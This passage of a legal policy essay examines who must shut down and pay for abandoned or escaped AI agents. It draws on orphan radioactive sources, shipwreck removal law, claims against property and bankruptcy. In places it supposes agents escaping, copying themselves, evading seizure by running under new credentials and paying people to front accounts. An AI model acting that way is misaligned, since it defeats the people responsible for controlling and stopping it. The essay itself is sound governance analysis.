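In 1985 a radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved out of its building and left behind a machine containing caesium-137 without telling the licensing authority. Two years later, scavengers took the machine apart for scrap. Four people died, and the authorities checked about 112,000 people for contamination. The clinic had a licence, so the law had named someone responsible, but nobody was looking after the machine.

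A radioactive source is called an orphan source if it has been abandoned, lost or stolen, or if regulators never controlled it. Under the Code of Conduct of the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, each state should keep a register of its most dangerous sources, make licence holders primarily responsible for them and have a strategy for recovering orphan sources. States should also arrange for the safe management of sources no longer in use, with funding where appropriate. The Code is not legally binding, but the IAEA has called on its members to make a political commitment to follow it.

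Under a 2013 Euratom directive, a country may license a high-activity radioactive source only if its holder has made financial provision for managing it after use, including if the holder becomes insolvent or closes. Each country must also have a way to pay for recovering orphan sources. Such a rule would have provided money to remove the machine from the Goiânia clinic, but someone would still have had to notice that it was there.

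An equivalent rule for AI would require D to deposit money before its agent could spend anything or access other people's computers. If D disappeared, the deposit would pay for E to shut the agent down and keep its records for any victims. Deleting software costs much less than burying caesium, so the deposit could be small for an agent on one rented machine.

Finding escaped copies is harder to fund in advance. A radioactive source is a single object with a serial number, and detectors at scrapyard gates can pick up its radiation. Caesium-137 also loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years. Software does not decay, and an AI agent can be difficult to distinguish from other software. Investigators might spend the whole deposit without knowing whether they had deleted the last copy.

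### Shipwrecks and compulsory insurance

The Nairobi wreck removal convention, in force since 2015, deals with an owner who has lost control of a ship. The registered owner must remove a wreck that is a hazard. The affected state sets a deadline, and if the owner misses it or cannot be reached, the state can remove the wreck at the owner's expense.

The convention also makes it difficult for the owner to avoid paying. It defines the registered owner as the one registered at the time of the accident, so selling the wreck to a shell company afterwards doesn't transfer the liability. Ships of 300 gross tonnage or more must carry insurance or other financial security for the cost of removal. The state can claim directly from the insurer, which cannot use the owner's bankruptcy as a reason not to pay. The insurer can, however, cap its payment at an amount based on the ship's size.

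For AI, this suggests that the controller registered when an agent escaped should have to get it shut down. If that controller did not answer in time, a regulator could order the host to act, and the controller's insurer would pay for the work. There would then be money to stop D's agent even though D was bankrupt.

However, a wreck usually stays where it sank, and an insurer knows the size of the ship. An agent may have spread to countries that have not joined the agreement, and insurers have no measure like tonnage for estimating how many copies it will make. They would probably insist on a low limit on payouts, if they offered this cover at all.

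### Claims against the system itself

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests a remedy that does not require finding a controller. A ship can cause enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it if the owner does not come forward and pay. Under the paper's proposal, courts could similarly seize an ownerless agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

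The paper considers requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor instead, but argues that this would not be enough. A sponsor may die or hide, and one who can be found may claim that no one could have controlled or foreseen the agent's decisions. Last-controller rules and compulsory insurance would partly answer that objection, but only for agents that started with a known sponsor.

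A court can hear a claim against a thing without making the thing a legal person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that such claims can reach owners who are absent or unknown, and that the judgment binds everyone with an interest in the thing. American courts have heard cases against 422 casks of wine and packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". A state that bans legal personality for AI could presumably still allow a claim against an AI agent's wallet.

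Victims can collect from an AI system's wallet only if there is money in it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes a registered fund or insurance, modelled on the Roman *peculium*, a sum that a slave owner let a slave trade with and that limited the owner's liability. Pearson and Cowen consider requiring ownerless agents to hold assets, though they call this an exploratory test, not a recommendation. They are more confident that the money could compensate victims than that it would make agents behave better, since compensation requires only enough money where a court can reach it.

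One problem with their idea, Pearson and Cowen note, is that an agent that had to post capital to register would first have to earn the money outside the system or borrow it. The agent could also pay someone with few assets to open an account in their own name, and victims would then be suing that person.

Seizure also requires something valuable within the court's reach. A ship may be worth millions and cannot sail while it is under arrest. A copy of an open-weight model would sell for almost nothing at auction, because anyone can download another one free. The server usually belongs to a host such as E, which has done nothing wrong. The remaining target is the agent's money. A bank will freeze an account if a court orders it to, but officials generally cannot move cryptocurrency without the private key. Pearson and Cowen cite a 2011 United Nations report that found that authorities seize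 less than 1% of laundered criminal proceeds.

Even a successful seizure may not stop the agent, which could keep running as a copy with new credentials. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests letting a copy inherit its parent's bad reputation, but this would not affect a copy that never registers.

Claims against the system itself are therefore most useful when the agent was openly earning money at the time its owner disappeared. If D's agent had $40,000 in a bank account in March, a deceived supplier could collect from that sum without waiting for the Crown to decide whether it wanted the money.

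### When C goes bankrupt

Suppose the law adopts a last-controller rule, and supplier C goes bankrupt after selling an agent to company D. The agent still has a controller because D runs it. Only C could repair the agent, so D may have to stop using it, but D can still switch it off.

C also ran its own agent on E's machines to find new customers. C remains the controller of that agent during the bankruptcy, so the liquidator has to switch it off or transfer it to a buyer who accepts responsibility for it. This exception to the liquidator's power to disclaim would cost creditors very little, since switching off an agent takes a few minutes. If the liquidator overlooks the agent and C dissolves, nobody is left to do this. E can then shut the agent down without becoming its controller, and C's deposit or insurance pays.

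| Company | Controller of C's own agent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A, developer | No | It never ran or owned this copy |
| B, modifier | No | The same |
| C, seller of the agent | Yes, until it transfers the agent or dissolves | It was the last to run it |
| D, deployer | No, but it remains the controller of its own agent | It never ran C's copy |
| E, host | No, even if it shuts the agent down | It acted only to prevent damage |

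If C left no deposit or insurance, victims will want the model's earlier developers to be held liable. B worked on the model before C but may be only a pseudonym. A, who worked on it before B, has money.

The animal rule, as worded, does not make A the controller of C's abandoned agent. B got its own copy of the weights when it downloaded them, and C later got another. A breeder who sells a puppy does not become its keeper again when the buyer abandons it, and A has even less connection with C's agent, because it never possessed that copy. A also cannot stop the agent and may never have heard of C. Thousands of companies may have used the same weights, and a rule that made A the controller of all their abandoned agents would give it a duty it could not perform.

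A chose to publish weights it could never recall, and it could foresee that some businesses using them would fail. That is a reason to make A help pay for dealing with abandoned agents, perhaps through a levy on large developers, or to make it liable for foreseeable catastrophes, as the Future of Life Institute proposes. It isn't a good reason to make A responsible for switching off C's agent. But if a copy escaped from A's own servers, A would be the last controller, and it would be fair to require A to help find the copy and to pay for the search.
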